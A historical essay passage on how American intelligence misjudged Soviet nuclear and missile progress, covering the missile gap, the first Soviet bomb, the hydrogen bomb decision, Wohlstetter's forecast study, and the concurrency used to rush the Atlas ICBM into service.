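Soviet leaders encouraged these fears. On 5 February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, announced that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". He was pressing the Western powers to leave Berlin, and a large missile force would have strengthened his position. In June, Proctor and his colleague Roland Inlow assessed Soviet statements about missiles for the CIA and accepted the claim of mass production as fact. The claim was false but easy to believe,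 because the Soviet Union had tested the first ICBM and launched the first satellites.

The number of test flights suggested a slower programme. By the summer of 1958 the CIA had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests, and then the tests stopped for a while. The expert panel, chaired by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft, had expected 20 to 30 more between November 1958 and July 1959, but by August 1959 it had counted 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was "deliberate", and the agencies stopped describing it as a crash effort. Even so, the panel thought that the Soviet Union could have 400 to 500 operational ICBMs by late 1962.

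The agencies had too few photographs to settle the question. The U-2 made only 24 flights over the Soviet Union, and at the height of the controversy President Eisenhower stopped them for sixteen months, partly because of Soviet protests. The planes photographed the main test centres but missed most of the areas where the Soviet Union might have put missiles. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers. He was on his way to photograph Plesetsk and Yur'ya in the north, where the Soviet Union was building launch sites. After that, Eisenhower sent no more U-2s over the country.

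### From factory floors to launchers

A missile can't be fired without a launcher, which needs fuel stores, guidance equipment and a trained crew. A country can therefore own many more missiles than it can fire at once. Early forecasts counted only missiles. By the end of the 1950s, analysts had learned from American ICBMs how bulky the supporting equipment was and how long it took to install. NIE 11-8-59, which the agencies approved in February 1960, was the first estimate to use launchers as its main measure. It forecast 175 to 270 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, 140 to 200 of them on launchers.

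The Air Force estimated missile production with the same method that had failed with the Bison bomber. Its analysts measured the floor space of missile plants in U-2 photographs, assumed that the Soviet Union used the space efficiently, and added more plants to their projection once the first had reached full production. The low end of the range in NIE 11-8-59 was based on the output of one plant, and the high end on the output of two. These figures showed what Soviet industry could produce if the government ordered it to, but not whether the government had given that order.

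The agencies judged how many missiles the Soviet Union wanted partly by calculating how many it would need for various purposes, such as destroying the bases of the Strategic Air Command, which operated America's nuclear bombers. In the foreword to *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, published by the Office of the Historian, the agencies warned that these calculations were "especially sensitive" to any difference between their own assumptions and those of Soviet planners. Like Compton in 1942, the analysts risked assuming that their rival thought as they did.

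Soviet leaders probably decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few SS-6s and wait for a smaller missile. The SS-6 was huge and needed a massive launch site served by its own railway. It also burned very cold liquid fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. These drawbacks mattered little for launching satellites, so analysts who studied the test flights and space launches saw a powerful, reliable rocket and had little reason to suspect that Soviet leaders did not want many.

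In 1960 the agencies re-examined all the evidence. They reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only Tyuratam, the test range. They also had no direct evidence of how fast the Soviet Union was making ICBMs, according to NIE 11-8-60 in the Office of the Historian collection. They could not agree on an estimate, so they drew up three "illustrative" Soviet programmes, A, B and C, and each agency chose one. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, chose A, with 400 launchers by mid-1963. The Air Force chose B, with 700, and the Army and Navy chose C, with 200. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives the corresponding forecasts for mid-1961 as 150 for A, 200 for B and 50 for C.

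The Army's head of intelligence objected in a footnote that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that rejecting it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". Groves had rejected the same kind of evidence about Germany in 1944. Inlow's estimate, based on American experience, supports the Army's objection. He calculated that the Soviet Union might need up to 500,000 construction workers and numerous factories to deploy 500 missiles by the forecast dates. It could probably have hidden ten launchers in the areas that the U-2 had missed, but hiding all signs of half a million workers would have been much harder. The failure to find launchers was therefore strong evidence against a large force but not against a small one.

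Most of the agencies did not draw this conclusion. Howard Stoertz, a CIA analyst who reviewed the affair in 1968, wrote in a paper included in the CIA history that the estimators had refused to treat a lack of firm evidence of deployment as evidence that nothing had been deployed. That reasoning justified a warning that launchers might exist, but it gave the estimators no grounds for forecasting 150 of them.

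### Leaks and the 1960 election

The estimates were secret, but people with their own reasons for talking told politicians about them. The most active of these politicians was Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator who had been Secretary of the Air Force and hoped to run for president. In 1958 his former assistant, Thomas Lanphier, told him that the CIA was missing Soviet missile tests. Lanphier now worked for Convair, which made the Atlas missile and could expect a bigger contract if the Soviet force looked bigger. Symington took him to see CIA director Allen Dulles, who had the claim investigated. The investigators found nothing to support it and suspected that Lanphier's Air Force sources had also counted tests of shorter-range missiles.

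Lanphier noticed a real contradiction. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it, so a country that had carried out six could not deploy hundreds within a year or two. He took this as a sign that the CIA had missed some tests. Over the following months, Dulles and his staff came to accept the other explanation, that their forecast was too high.

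Symington complained to Eisenhower in August 1958, but the president had reasons to doubt him. He had asked an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, what had happened to the bomber gap, and Goodpaster reported that the estimate had assumed a second factory and production rates that turned out to be false. Eisenhower also knew what the U-2 was finding, but could not tell Congress because the flights were secret. He was therefore fairly calm about the missile gap, while his critics thought him ignorant or complacent. Even so, his administration was still hurrying the Atlas into service.

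Outside the government, even careful analysts had only part of the evidence. RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, stopped receiving the full National Intelligence Estimates after 1958 and saw only Air Force figures, or the still higher ones from the Strategic Air Command. Its strategists sensibly tried to allow for error by studying attacks with 150 or 250 Soviet missiles instead of 500, but even 150 was too high. Kaplan points out that they could not have known that some agencies expected only 50.

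When the official numbers began to fall, many in Congress suspected a trick. In January 1960 Thomas Gates, the Secretary of Defense, told a House committee that there was no missile gap, because the agencies now estimated what the Soviet Union intended to build rather than what it could build. A year earlier, his predecessor had said that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing by demanding to know why Allen Dulles, the CIA director, had changed the "yardstick". Dulles replied that he also had new evidence about Soviet decisions. Johnson's question was fair, since a government can make a threat look smaller by changing its method, but the old method had treated what the Soviet Union could build as what it intended to build.

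John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the common story that Eisenhower's officials kept him uninformed. Dulles briefed him on Soviet missiles on 23 July 1960. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles referred him to the Defense Department.

Kennedy may still not have known that the gap was false. About a week after the briefing, the CIA was still forecasting 150 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. In 1957, the United States had planned to have fewer than half that many Atlas missiles by 1961. Day says that CIA analysts believed the Soviet Union had no more than a dozen ICBMs. That fits their estimate that about ten were already deployed, but their forecast for the following year was much higher. An honest briefing could have left Kennedy thinking that the Soviet Union had few missiles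 now and would soon be well ahead.

### Satellites and a spy

In August 1960, after more than a dozen failures, the CIA's Corona satellite returned its first film from orbit. That mission covered more of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights combined, but in much less detail. It found no ICBM sites. A second mission in December photographed Plesetsk, and by the summer of 1961 better pictures had revealed several launch complexes under construction.

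These photographs also helped analysts interpret the empty areas. The launch pads at the new complexes resembled a simplified pair at Tyuratam, where the Soviet Union was testing smaller missiles, so analysts now knew what to look for and could rule out many of the places they had suspected. The photographs also showed that builders had started the complex at Yur'ya in the autumn of 1959 and had still not finished it. If a site took about two years to build, the number of working launchers could not jump within a few months.

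Meanwhile the CIA and British intelligence had gained a source inside the Soviet general staff. Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, a military intelligence officer, first contacted them in August 1960 and met them in April 1961. He told them that the missile gap was a hoax, and that Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a great ICBM force that hardly existed. He also warned that the Soviet Union would build many missiles in time. Parkinson and Potter judge that his word alone could not have settled the matter, but it supported a view that had been almost heretical in the agencies.

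An accident in October 1960 gave American analysts another clue. A new missile exploded at Tyuratam and killed Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the Soviet missile forces. The Soviet government said he had died in an air crash. The analysts noticed an unusual number of flights into the area, heard of an explosion from secret sources, and gradually worked out that the missile was not an SS-6. If the Soviet Union already had a replacement on the launch pad, it had less reason to build the SS-6 in large numbers.

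The estimates fell in stages. In May 1961 the CIA thought the Soviet Union probably had 50 to 100 ICBMs on launchers, though its briefing notes added that the number could be below 50 on a strict reading of the evidence. On 21 September the intelligence agencies issued NIE 11-8/1-61, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961), which put the current Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50. The later counts in the table come from Parkinson and Potter.

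| Estimate | Date forecast | CIA or majority | Army and Navy | Air Force | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIE 11-8-60 (August 1960) | mid-1961 | 150 | 50 | 200 | 4 |
| NIE 11-8-60 (August 1960) | mid-1963 | 400 | 200 | 700 | 91 |
| NIE 11-8-61 (June 1961) | mid-1961 | 50–100 | "a few" | at least 120 | 4 |
| NIE 11-8-61 (June 1961) | mid-1963 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 550 | 91 |
| NIE 11-8/1-61 (September 1961) | September 1961 | 10–25 | joined majority | about 50 | 4 (mid-1961) |
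| NIE 11-8/1-61 (September 1961) | mid-1963 | 75–125 | joined majority | about 250 | 91 |

*Soviet ICBM launchers, or ICBMs on launchers. The count leaves out any missiles kept in reserve.*

The September estimate was still too high for 1961, because the agencies had good coverage of only a little more than half of the areas most likely to contain launchers and allowed for some they had not found. By 1963 they had established that the Soviet Union had deployed the SS-6 on only four launchers, all at one complex, according to the Office of the Historian edition of that year's estimate. Their September forecast for mid-1963, however, was about right.

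Khrushchev's boasts had some basis in the Soviet Union's medium-range missiles. The new evidence supported the agencies' existing estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for these missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. The Soviet Union had put its early effort into threatening America's allies, and had used the size of its medium-range force, along with Sputnik, to suggest a much greater threat to America itself.

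The columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to spread fear of the gap, published the main finding four days after the agencies issued it. In the spring of 1963, with the American missile build-up well under way, Kennedy asked his national security adviser for a history of how the mistake had come about. A memo titled "But Where Did the Missile Gap Go?" circulated among officials that May.

### How far the services' budgets explain the error

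Bird and Bird find it unsurprising that the Air Force exaggerated the most, since it had the most to gain from a large Soviet threat. A big Soviet missile force justified more American bombers and missiles, which the Air Force would operate. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave lower estimates. In August 1960, the more an agency stood to gain from a large Soviet threat, the higher its estimate was.

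The sizes of the errors suggest that rivalry between the services was only part of the explanation. For mid-1961, the Air Force's forecast was four times that of the Army and Navy. But the Army and Navy forecast was still more than twelve times the later count, although both services had a motive to keep it low. Mistakes that all the agencies shared therefore mattered more than the rivalry. For mid-1963, the Army and Navy overestimated by a factor of only about two, while the Air Force's forecast was three and a half times theirs. The services' interests may have influenced distant forecasts more because evidence constrained those forecasts less.

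The CIA had no missile program of its own to fund, yet it still chose an estimate of 150 Soviet missiles. Kaplan writes that it was slow to correct the forecast because, as with the bombers, it had no other estimate and did not know where to find the data for one. Stoertz adds in the CIA history that the estimators meant to adjust their numbers gradually. The Senate's rough treatment of Dulles must have made a sudden cut harder.

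Air Force officers also believed that the Soviet leaders wanted clear military superiority, not just a force that could deter an attack. This belief gave them a reason to expect more Soviet missiles, regardless of the Air Force's budget. But the service chose which officers made the estimate, and according to Kaplan it constantly pressed them to make their figures fit its spending plans. Some at the Strategic Air Command went further and claimed in briefings that the Soviet Union had hidden ICBMs in barns and medieval monasteries.

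The clearest sign of bias is the Air Force's dissent of September 1961, because by then the agencies had much the same new evidence and only the Air Force rejected the conclusion. In the Office of the Historian text, the Air Force's head of intelligence pointed out that the SS-6 had been ready for over eighteen months and that Soviet engineers could have adapted the new pads to fire it. The photographs did not rule out these possibilities. He also argued that Khrushchev's aggressive foreign policy indicated a substantial ICBM force. But Khrushchev would have behaved the same way if he were bluffing, and Penkovsky had reported that he was bluffing.

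British analysts worked from very similar raw evidence and estimated the Soviet ICBM programme more accurately than American analysts did. The more likely reason is that analysts in the two countries began with different assumptions about what the Soviet Union would build, and both were slow to give them up. A less likely reason is that the British were not under pressure from an air force that wanted hundreds of ICBMs. They were free of that pressure when estimating medium- and intermediate-range Soviet missiles too, which could reach Britain, yet those estimates were relatively poor for most of the period.

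## An underestimated rival and the decision to build the hydrogen bomb

American analysts could also underestimate a rival. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan. Five days earlier, the CIA had reported that the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1950 and the most probable was mid-1953. An American aircraft collected radioactive debris from the explosion in early September, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September. According to Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, the CIA's estimators had so little contact with the scientific side of intelligence that they repeated the mid-1953 date three days before Truman's announcement.

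A government that trusted these forecasts would have felt safe for four more years. The Americans who pressed for a hydrogen bomb that autumn had just seen a reassuring estimate proved wrong, and they were right that the Soviet Union was working on a hydrogen bomb too.

### Why the forecasts were too late

In October 1946 American analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 they doubted it would come before 1953. Steury (2005) observes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that the analysts' dates became more precise and less accurate as they studied the question.

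According to a State Department (1949) note, the July 1949 estimate assumed that the Soviet Union would solve its remaining problems fairly quickly, because military planners used these reports and wanted to be safe. Even so, the estimate's earliest date for a Soviet atomic bomb was ten months too late.

In June 1947 the analysts had also tried a worst-case estimate. They thought the Soviet Union had at best a small experimental reactor, like the one the Americans first ran in December 1942. The Americans had gone from that reactor to a bomb in about two years and seven months. The same interval from June 1947 ends in January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit". But the first Soviet reactor had started in December 1946, and the bomb test followed two years and eight months later. Steury thinks the American timetable was a poor guide, because Soviet scientists had spies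 to help them and knew that a bomb would work. Yet the time from reactor to bomb was almost the same in both countries, and the estimate was wrong because the analysts counted from six months after the Soviet reactor started. Compton had been wrong to assume that Germany would match the American pace. The same assumption was nearly right about the Soviet Union in 1947, but the analysts treated it as the worst case and expected slower progress.

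The analysts expected slower Soviet progress mainly because they thought the Soviet Union was short of uranium. The United States had a near-monopoly on high-grade ore, which was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only one or two per cent. The analysts estimated Soviet reserves from prewar geological surveys and missed deposits in the Urals that the Soviet Union was mining by 1946.

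The analysts also had good evidence against their own figure. In January 1947 an informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside nuclear work, where it helped to turn ore into uranium metal, and the shipments implied that the Soviet Union could be making as much as 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts saw that this would supply two large plutonium reactors, but they concluded that the programme could not be going well, because by their estimate the ore did not exist. In July 1949, according to the State Department note, they still thought that about four-fifths of Soviet uranium came from outside the country, and that the mines in Saxony, which in fact produced uranium until 1990, would be empty in about a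 year.

Espionage saved the Soviet Union time as well. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, was among the spies who described the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet engineers built a copy. Steury notes that the CIA's analysts did not believe spying had helped the Soviet project at all. They still held this view in July 1950, four months after a British court convicted Fuchs.

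After Hiroshima, Stalin had given the bomb project first claim on labour and materials and put Lavrenti Beria, the head of his secret police, in charge. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), written that October, attributed the early test to this "top priority". Stalin was hurrying because he feared a rival, and he was right that the United States was ahead, since it already had the bomb. The hurry left the Soviets with a production system that Nuclear Weapon Archive describes as very inefficient and hazardous. According to the archive, fixing it took so much effort that the second Soviet test came more than two years after the first. Beria had also kept some improvements out of the first bomb.

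Burr writes that the Soviet government kept its project secret, hoping to avoid an American build-up. It said nothing about its weapon in 1949, but ten years later Khrushchev boasted about missiles he did not have.

### The argument over the Super

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to heat and compress deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, until their nuclei fuse. American physicists had studied the idea since 1942 and called it the Super, but they had no workable design. After the Soviet test, three men in particular argued for building it quickly.

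The physicist Edward Teller had worked on the Super longer than anyone. In October 1945 he wrote to Enrico Fermi that if such a bomb was possible, Americans could not prevent it, only delay it by some years. He wrote this four years before there was a Soviet atomic bomb, so his view did not rest on any report of Soviet progress. Ernest Lawrence, who had warned in 1942 against underestimating the Germans, went to Washington in October 1949 with his colleague Luis Alvarez. They feared that Soviet scientists were already working hard on a hydrogen bomb and might finish first. Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote to Truman in November that the Soviets were technically able to build the weapon and that moral objections would not stop Stalin's government from doing so. He thought it unwise to give up any weapon that an enemy could reasonably be expected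 to have.

Lawrence's argument for hurrying depended on the Soviet Union being close to building a hydrogen bomb, while Strauss and Teller needed to show only that it could build one eventually.

The Commission asked its scientific advisers whether it should start an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October, and none of the eight members present supported one. They reported that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but that only a full test could show whether a design worked. Once a design worked, builders could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding cheap deuterium. The committee expected a bomb some hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, which nobody could use without killing enormous numbers of civilians. It recommended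 instead studying how to expand atomic bomb production and making more atomic bombs available for battlefield use.

The members disagreed about whether to renounce the Super unconditionally. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wrote that the United States should never build it, hoping to set an example. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted Truman to invite other countries to pledge not to build it either. They thought existing instruments would very probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge, and that American atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate.

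The majority doubted that the Soviet Union would build a hydrogen bomb soon, writing that it was "by no means certain that the Russians will produce one within a decade". They had just given an American effort better than even odds of success within five years, so a month after the Soviet surprise they were again assuming that the rival would be slow. But their argument did not depend on this assumption. If the Soviet Union did build a hydrogen bomb and use it, they wrote, a reply with the large American stock of atomic bombs would be "comparably effective". In their view, *D*, the loss from letting the rival win, was small, so a high *p* would not justify a race.

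Oppenheimer's position has since caused some confusion. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he said at his 1954 security hearing that the committee had told the Commission its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent. When pressed on the majority's statement, he agreed that the majority had opposed the programme itself and not just a crash effort.

### Truman's decision and the Fuchs confession

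Three of the five commissioners opposed going ahead. In a memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* (1949), the commissioners told Truman that the question could not finally be resolved within the Commission. He referred it to a committee made up of Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, and the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal. The committee recommended going ahead, though Lilienthal had doubts. By the usual account, when they met Truman on 31 January 1950, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when they said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice.

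Truman asked whether the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb. He did not ask how far it had got, and nobody in the room could have told him. The Soviet atomic test was enough evidence that it could, because it had shown that Soviet scientists could do difficult weapons work sooner than expected.

Fuchs had confessed to British investigators a week earlier, on 24 January. There is little sign that the confession influenced Truman, who had been moving towards approval for some time. It did affect later decisions, because Fuchs had taken part in American discussions of the Super and officials had to assume that the Soviet Union knew whatever he knew. In February an army general, Herbert Loper, produced a worst-case estimate that a Soviet hydrogen bomb might already be in production. The Defense Department asked for an all-out programme, and in March Truman approved speeding up the work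 and preparing for manufacture.

### What the Soviet Union was doing

The fullest account is *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (1996) by German Goncharov, a physicist who joined the Soviet hydrogen bomb project in 1952. It describes a small theoretical effort that began in the mid-1940s, when spies and newspapers reported American interest in a superbomb. In November 1945, Beria sent a physicist to Copenhagen to ask Niels Bohr about it. Bohr replied that he believed a bomb made of some new substance was "unreal". The project's directors were not fully convinced, but they concentrated on the atomic bomb.

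In March 1948 Fuchs gave his Soviet contact a detailed description of the Super. Stalin and Beria read it as direct evidence that the United States might be making major advances, and on 10 June the Soviet government ordered its weapons laboratory to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. A second order gave the Academy of Sciences 48 hours to set up a supporting group of theorists, which included the young Andrei Sakharov. Soviet leaders had overestimated their rival, much as Compton had, because the Americans were still doing theoretical studies of a design that did not work.

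By the end of 1948 Sakharov had thought of a different design, the Layer Cake, which alternated layers of uranium and hydrogen fuel around an atomic bomb. A conference in June 1949 adopted a research plan and recommended further steps, but Beria made no new administrative decisions until 31 January 1950, the day of Truman's announcement. In *The Race Accelerates* (1996), Goncharov reports that the committee in charge met within four days of the announcement. On 26 February the government ordered a one-megaton Layer Cake, with a test of a smaller model in June 1952 and the full bomb by 1954.

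| Step | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| First atomic test | July 1945 | August 1949 |
| Government orders work on a hydrogen bomb | January 1950 | June 1948 (feasibility), February 1950 (construction) |
| First large thermonuclear test | November 1952, device of 65 to 70 tons | August 1953, a bomb that an aircraft could carry |
| First test of a two-stage design light enough for an aircraft | March 1954 | November 1955 |

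In a two-stage design, radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate charge of hydrogen fuel, which allows much larger explosions than the Layer Cake. The Layer Cake, which the Soviet Union tested in August 1953, released about 400 kilotons. Nine months earlier, the United States had tested a 500-kiloton bomb that used only fission, which supports the committee's view that the country could answer an early hydrogen bomb with large atomic bombs. Atomic bombs could not match later hydrogen bombs, which released megatons.

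Strauss and Teller were right that the Soviet Union would pursue the weapon, and Lawrence was right that work had begun. Loper was wrong by more than three years. The committee's majority had said only that it was uncertain whether the Soviet Union would build the bomb within ten years, but it did so in less than four.

### Would the Soviet Union have matched American restraint?

Sakharov doubted that Stalin would have held back if the United States had renounced the hydrogen bomb. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria already understood what the weapon could do and would have taken an American renunciation for a trick or a sign of weakness. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, also thinks Stalin was unlikely to have held back. The timing supports them, since the Soviet government made hydrogen bomb research an official task in June 1948, nineteen months before Truman announced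 his decision.

McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser and later the author of a history of nuclear decisions, thought the United States should at least have tried for an agreement. A test ban appealed to him because each side could have checked the other's compliance from outside its territory. Fermi and Rabi had made a similar point in 1949, and the detection of the first Soviet test had already shown that such checks were practical for atomic explosions.

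Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in his 1975 article *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee, though overruled, had been basically correct to oppose the bomb. He tried to make the case without relying on Soviet goodwill, arguing that if the Soviet Union had gone ahead alone, American atomic bombs would have protected the United States while it caught up.

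Goncharov's dates suggest that American restraint would have slowed the Soviet programme without preventing it. American moves hurried it at least three times. The Soviet orders of February 1950 followed Truman's announcement. After the American test of November 1952, Beria told the scientists to "marshal every effort". They had been looking for an efficient design since 1952 but, by Goncharov's account, had lost enthusiasm. The American explosion of March 1954 convinced them that such a design existed, and they worked out the principle of the two-stage bomb within weeks.

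The first of these three is the least certain. The Soviet laboratory spent the summer of 1949 preparing its atomic test, which may be why Beria put off other decisions, and in December it was already recruiting more theorists for the hydrogen bomb. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014) says the success of the atomic test, not Truman, prompted the high-priority effort. Goncharov's chronology is more detailed, and a meeting within four days is unlikely to be a coincidence, but the programme would probably have grown in 1950 anyway.

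### Wohlstetter's count of the forecasts

In the 1960s the United States again underestimated the Soviet Union, this time over numbers of missiles and bombers. By then many critics of American policy believed that the Pentagon regularly exaggerated Soviet forces and so drove an arms race. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, tested this by comparing 51 long-range forecasts with what the Soviet Union deployed. He took the forecasts from the Secretary of Defense's annual statements between 1962 and 1971, because the Secretary used these figures to justify programmes and said his highest figure exceeded the highest intelligence estimate.

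The middle of the forecast range was too high in only two of the 51 cases, and the top of the range reached the true number only nine times. For ICBMs, the middle forecast averaged two-thirds of the eventual total. That comparison understates the error, because much of each total was launchers that analysts could already see standing or under construction. Wohlstetter found that, counting only launchers still to come, the Soviet Union built about three times as many ICBMs as forecast.

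He thought embarrassment over the missile gap had pushed forecasters from overestimating Soviet forces to underestimating them. They also assumed that Soviet leaders shared a belief common among American strategists, that a country needed only enough missiles to destroy a few cities. They therefore expected the Soviet Union to stop at about 200 missiles and then, as the number kept rising, at equality with the United States. Even when the Soviet force grew from 340 operational launchers to 720 in a year, the Secretary predicted in his statement that the growth would slow.

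Wohlstetter also denied that a large estimate must lead to a large response. McNamara decided against a full missile defence of American cities because he expected too many Soviet missiles for it to work. In the early 1950s the United States had spent heavily on defences against bombers, partly because planners underestimated how soon missiles would make those defences obsolete. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)*, added that American spending on strategic forces had fallen by a factor of nearly three since the mid-1950s, and concluded that the two countries were rivals but were not racing. The strategist Colin Gray (1982) accepted this only in part, pointing out in *Understanding the Arms Race* that each country was still "almost desperately attentive" to the other's weapons programmes.

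The magazine *Foreign Policy* printed three replies with the second article. Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, and Jeremy Stone, who ran the Federation of American Scientists, said that no serious analyst believed estimates were always too high. They also objected that Wohlstetter had counted missiles and bombers but left out what the missiles could do. In the same years, the Pentagon had expected the Soviet Union to make its missiles more accurate and fit them with several independently aimed warheads sooner than it did. The Pentagon had also expected Chinese ICBMs far too early, and had used that forecast to argue for starting an American missile defence at once. These were the forecasts that officials had used to justify new weapons. Halperin and Stone added that officials could choose which secrets to release, and so could make a small threat look large whatever the classified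 estimate said.

Paul Nitze, who had directed the writing of NSC 68, recalled another large overestimate. In the early 1960s analysts had expected the Soviet Union to deploy about 2,000 long-range anti-missile interceptors and several thousand short-range ones, but by 1974 it had fewer than 100. Nitze did not think the forecast was foolish. The United States had put multiple warheads on its missiles partly to get through these expected defences, and Soviet planners then abandoned one system because it could not stop so many warheads. If Nitze was right, the estimate proved wrong partly because the United States had acted on it.

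Joseph Alsop, who said he had coined the phrase "missile gap", still defended his old fears. He estimated that about 30 per cent of intelligence analysts feared a gap in October 1960, and argued that Eisenhower had therefore accepted a 30 per cent chance of national destruction to save money. But the share of analysts who hold an opinion is not the probability that it is true, and Alsop, like Groves, did not account for the danger that the extra weapons would add.

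Wohlstetter's count is sound for what he measured, and it disproves the claim that American forecasts were always too high. Halperin and Stone were right that it is little guide to the forecasts that determined how fast particular American programmes moved. Overestimates also returned in the 1970s, when some projections gave the Soviet Union as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, according to Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). Podvig concludes that the United States seriously overestimated what the Soviet ICBM force could do.

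### Errors in both directions

Halperin and Stone saw a pattern in which American analysts were slow to believe that the Soviet Union could make a major technical advance, then too quick to assume that it could mass-produce the result, and then surprised at how long production went on. The atomic bomb fits the first part, the bomber and missile gaps fit the second, and Wohlstetter's ICBMs fit the third. The German bomb does not fit, since the Americans expected it far too early, and analysts had more respect for Heisenberg than for Soviet physicists they had hardly heard of.

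A leader therefore cannot correct estimates by always discounting them or always adding a margin. The worst-case estimate of 1947 was too optimistic because it relied on a mistaken starting date, and making other assumptions more pessimistic would not have revealed the mistake. An error in one direction can also lead to an error in the other. Wohlstetter traces the missile gap partly to the discovery in 1957 that analysts had expected the first Soviet ICBM test too late. Loper's February 1950 estimate followed a forecast that had underestimated Soviet progress by years. Leaders are most likely to demand a new estimate just after a surprise, when analysts are most afraid of repeating their last mistake.

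If an estimate of a rival's progress can be wrong by years in either direction, a plan that works whenever the rival finishes is safer than one that depends on a date. The General Advisory Committee's plan came close to this, because building more atomic bombs and monitoring for foreign tests would have been useful whether the Soviet Union needed four years or ten. But the plan assumed that atomic bombs could deter an enemy with hydrogen bombs, and no estimate of Soviet progress could have shown whether that was true.

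## What hurried weapons programmes left untested

The US Air Force planned the Atlas, its first ICBM, around a target date. In February 1954 a committee of scientists under the mathematician John von Neumann reported that the missile could be in service by 1960 if work sped up. The Air Staff had earlier preferred to go more slowly and have engineers develop the engines, fuselage, guidance and re-entry vehicle before building a test missile, according to Warren Museum's *Atlas (SM-65)*. A 1953 compromise plan, described in *U.S. Strategic Missile and Armament Systems (1950s–60s)*, would have continued development until some time after 1964.

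Lighter hydrogen warheads had made the Atlas missile easier to build, but fear of Soviet progress gave it priority. In February 1955 a panel led by James Killian, the president of MIT, cited that progress when it urged that the Atlas come before every other programme (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *The Day of the Atlas*, 2009). Eisenhower agreed in September. Spires (2021), in *Assured Access*, quotes his order not to tolerate "any of the delays which may attend normal development". That December, before any Atlas had flown, a directive called for 120 missiles on three bases by January 1960 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Ten Crucial Years’ Highlights of the USAF Missile Program*).

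These decisions came about two years before the highest missile-gap forecasts, so those forecasts cannot explain the original deadline. The Soviet programme that Killian's panel feared was real. Domestic politics also affected the schedule. In 1956 Eisenhower's drive to cut defence spending reduced the planned Atlas force and delayed full deployment to March 1961, and only Sputnik ended the cuts. Bair (2003), in *An Examination of Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Development Within the United States*, thinks that even Sputnik could not speed up development because the engineers were already working at full effort, though he also mentions that the programme had just lost a fifth of its funding. He finds a larger effect on the number of missiles, as the Atlas force grew from four squadrons to twelve. The exaggerated estimates of the late 1950s therefore mainly led the Air Force to order more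 of a missile that did not yet work reliably.

### How concurrency saved time

A military service normally researches a weapon, builds and flies a prototype, then produces and deploys the weapon. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's missile programme, carried out these stages at the same time. He compared the task to making General Motors build roads, bridges and service stations for its cars and teach people to drive them.

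His staff worked backwards from 1960. They estimated that the factory for the first prototypes would take 26 months to build, the bases 40 months, and the training of crews and mechanics 33 months. These jobs would take 99 months one after another, without counting flight tests, but only 40 if done side by side. To have a base ready by January 1960, the builders had to start by September 1956, nine months before the first Atlas flew. Concurrency therefore meant, in a definition that Bair quotes, making decisions "well in advance of the receipt of test data". If a later test revealed a fault, the Air Force had to rebuild whatever it had already made.

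Schriever also spent money to save time. He hired competing firms to design the engines, guidance and re-entry vehicle, and in 1955 his staff began a second missile, the Titan, in case the Atlas failed. This was expensive but removed no tests. His engineers tested parts on the ground wherever they could, using the versions the factory would produce. But they gave up the chance to learn from flight tests before building the launch sites.

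Outside review shrank too. Schriever had needed to consult a series of offices, but from late 1955 he submitted one development plan a year to a single committee. In December 1960 GAO's *Findings Resulting From Initial Review of the Ballistic Missile Programs* reported that Congress's auditors could not get access to basic information and records.

### From the first flights to alert

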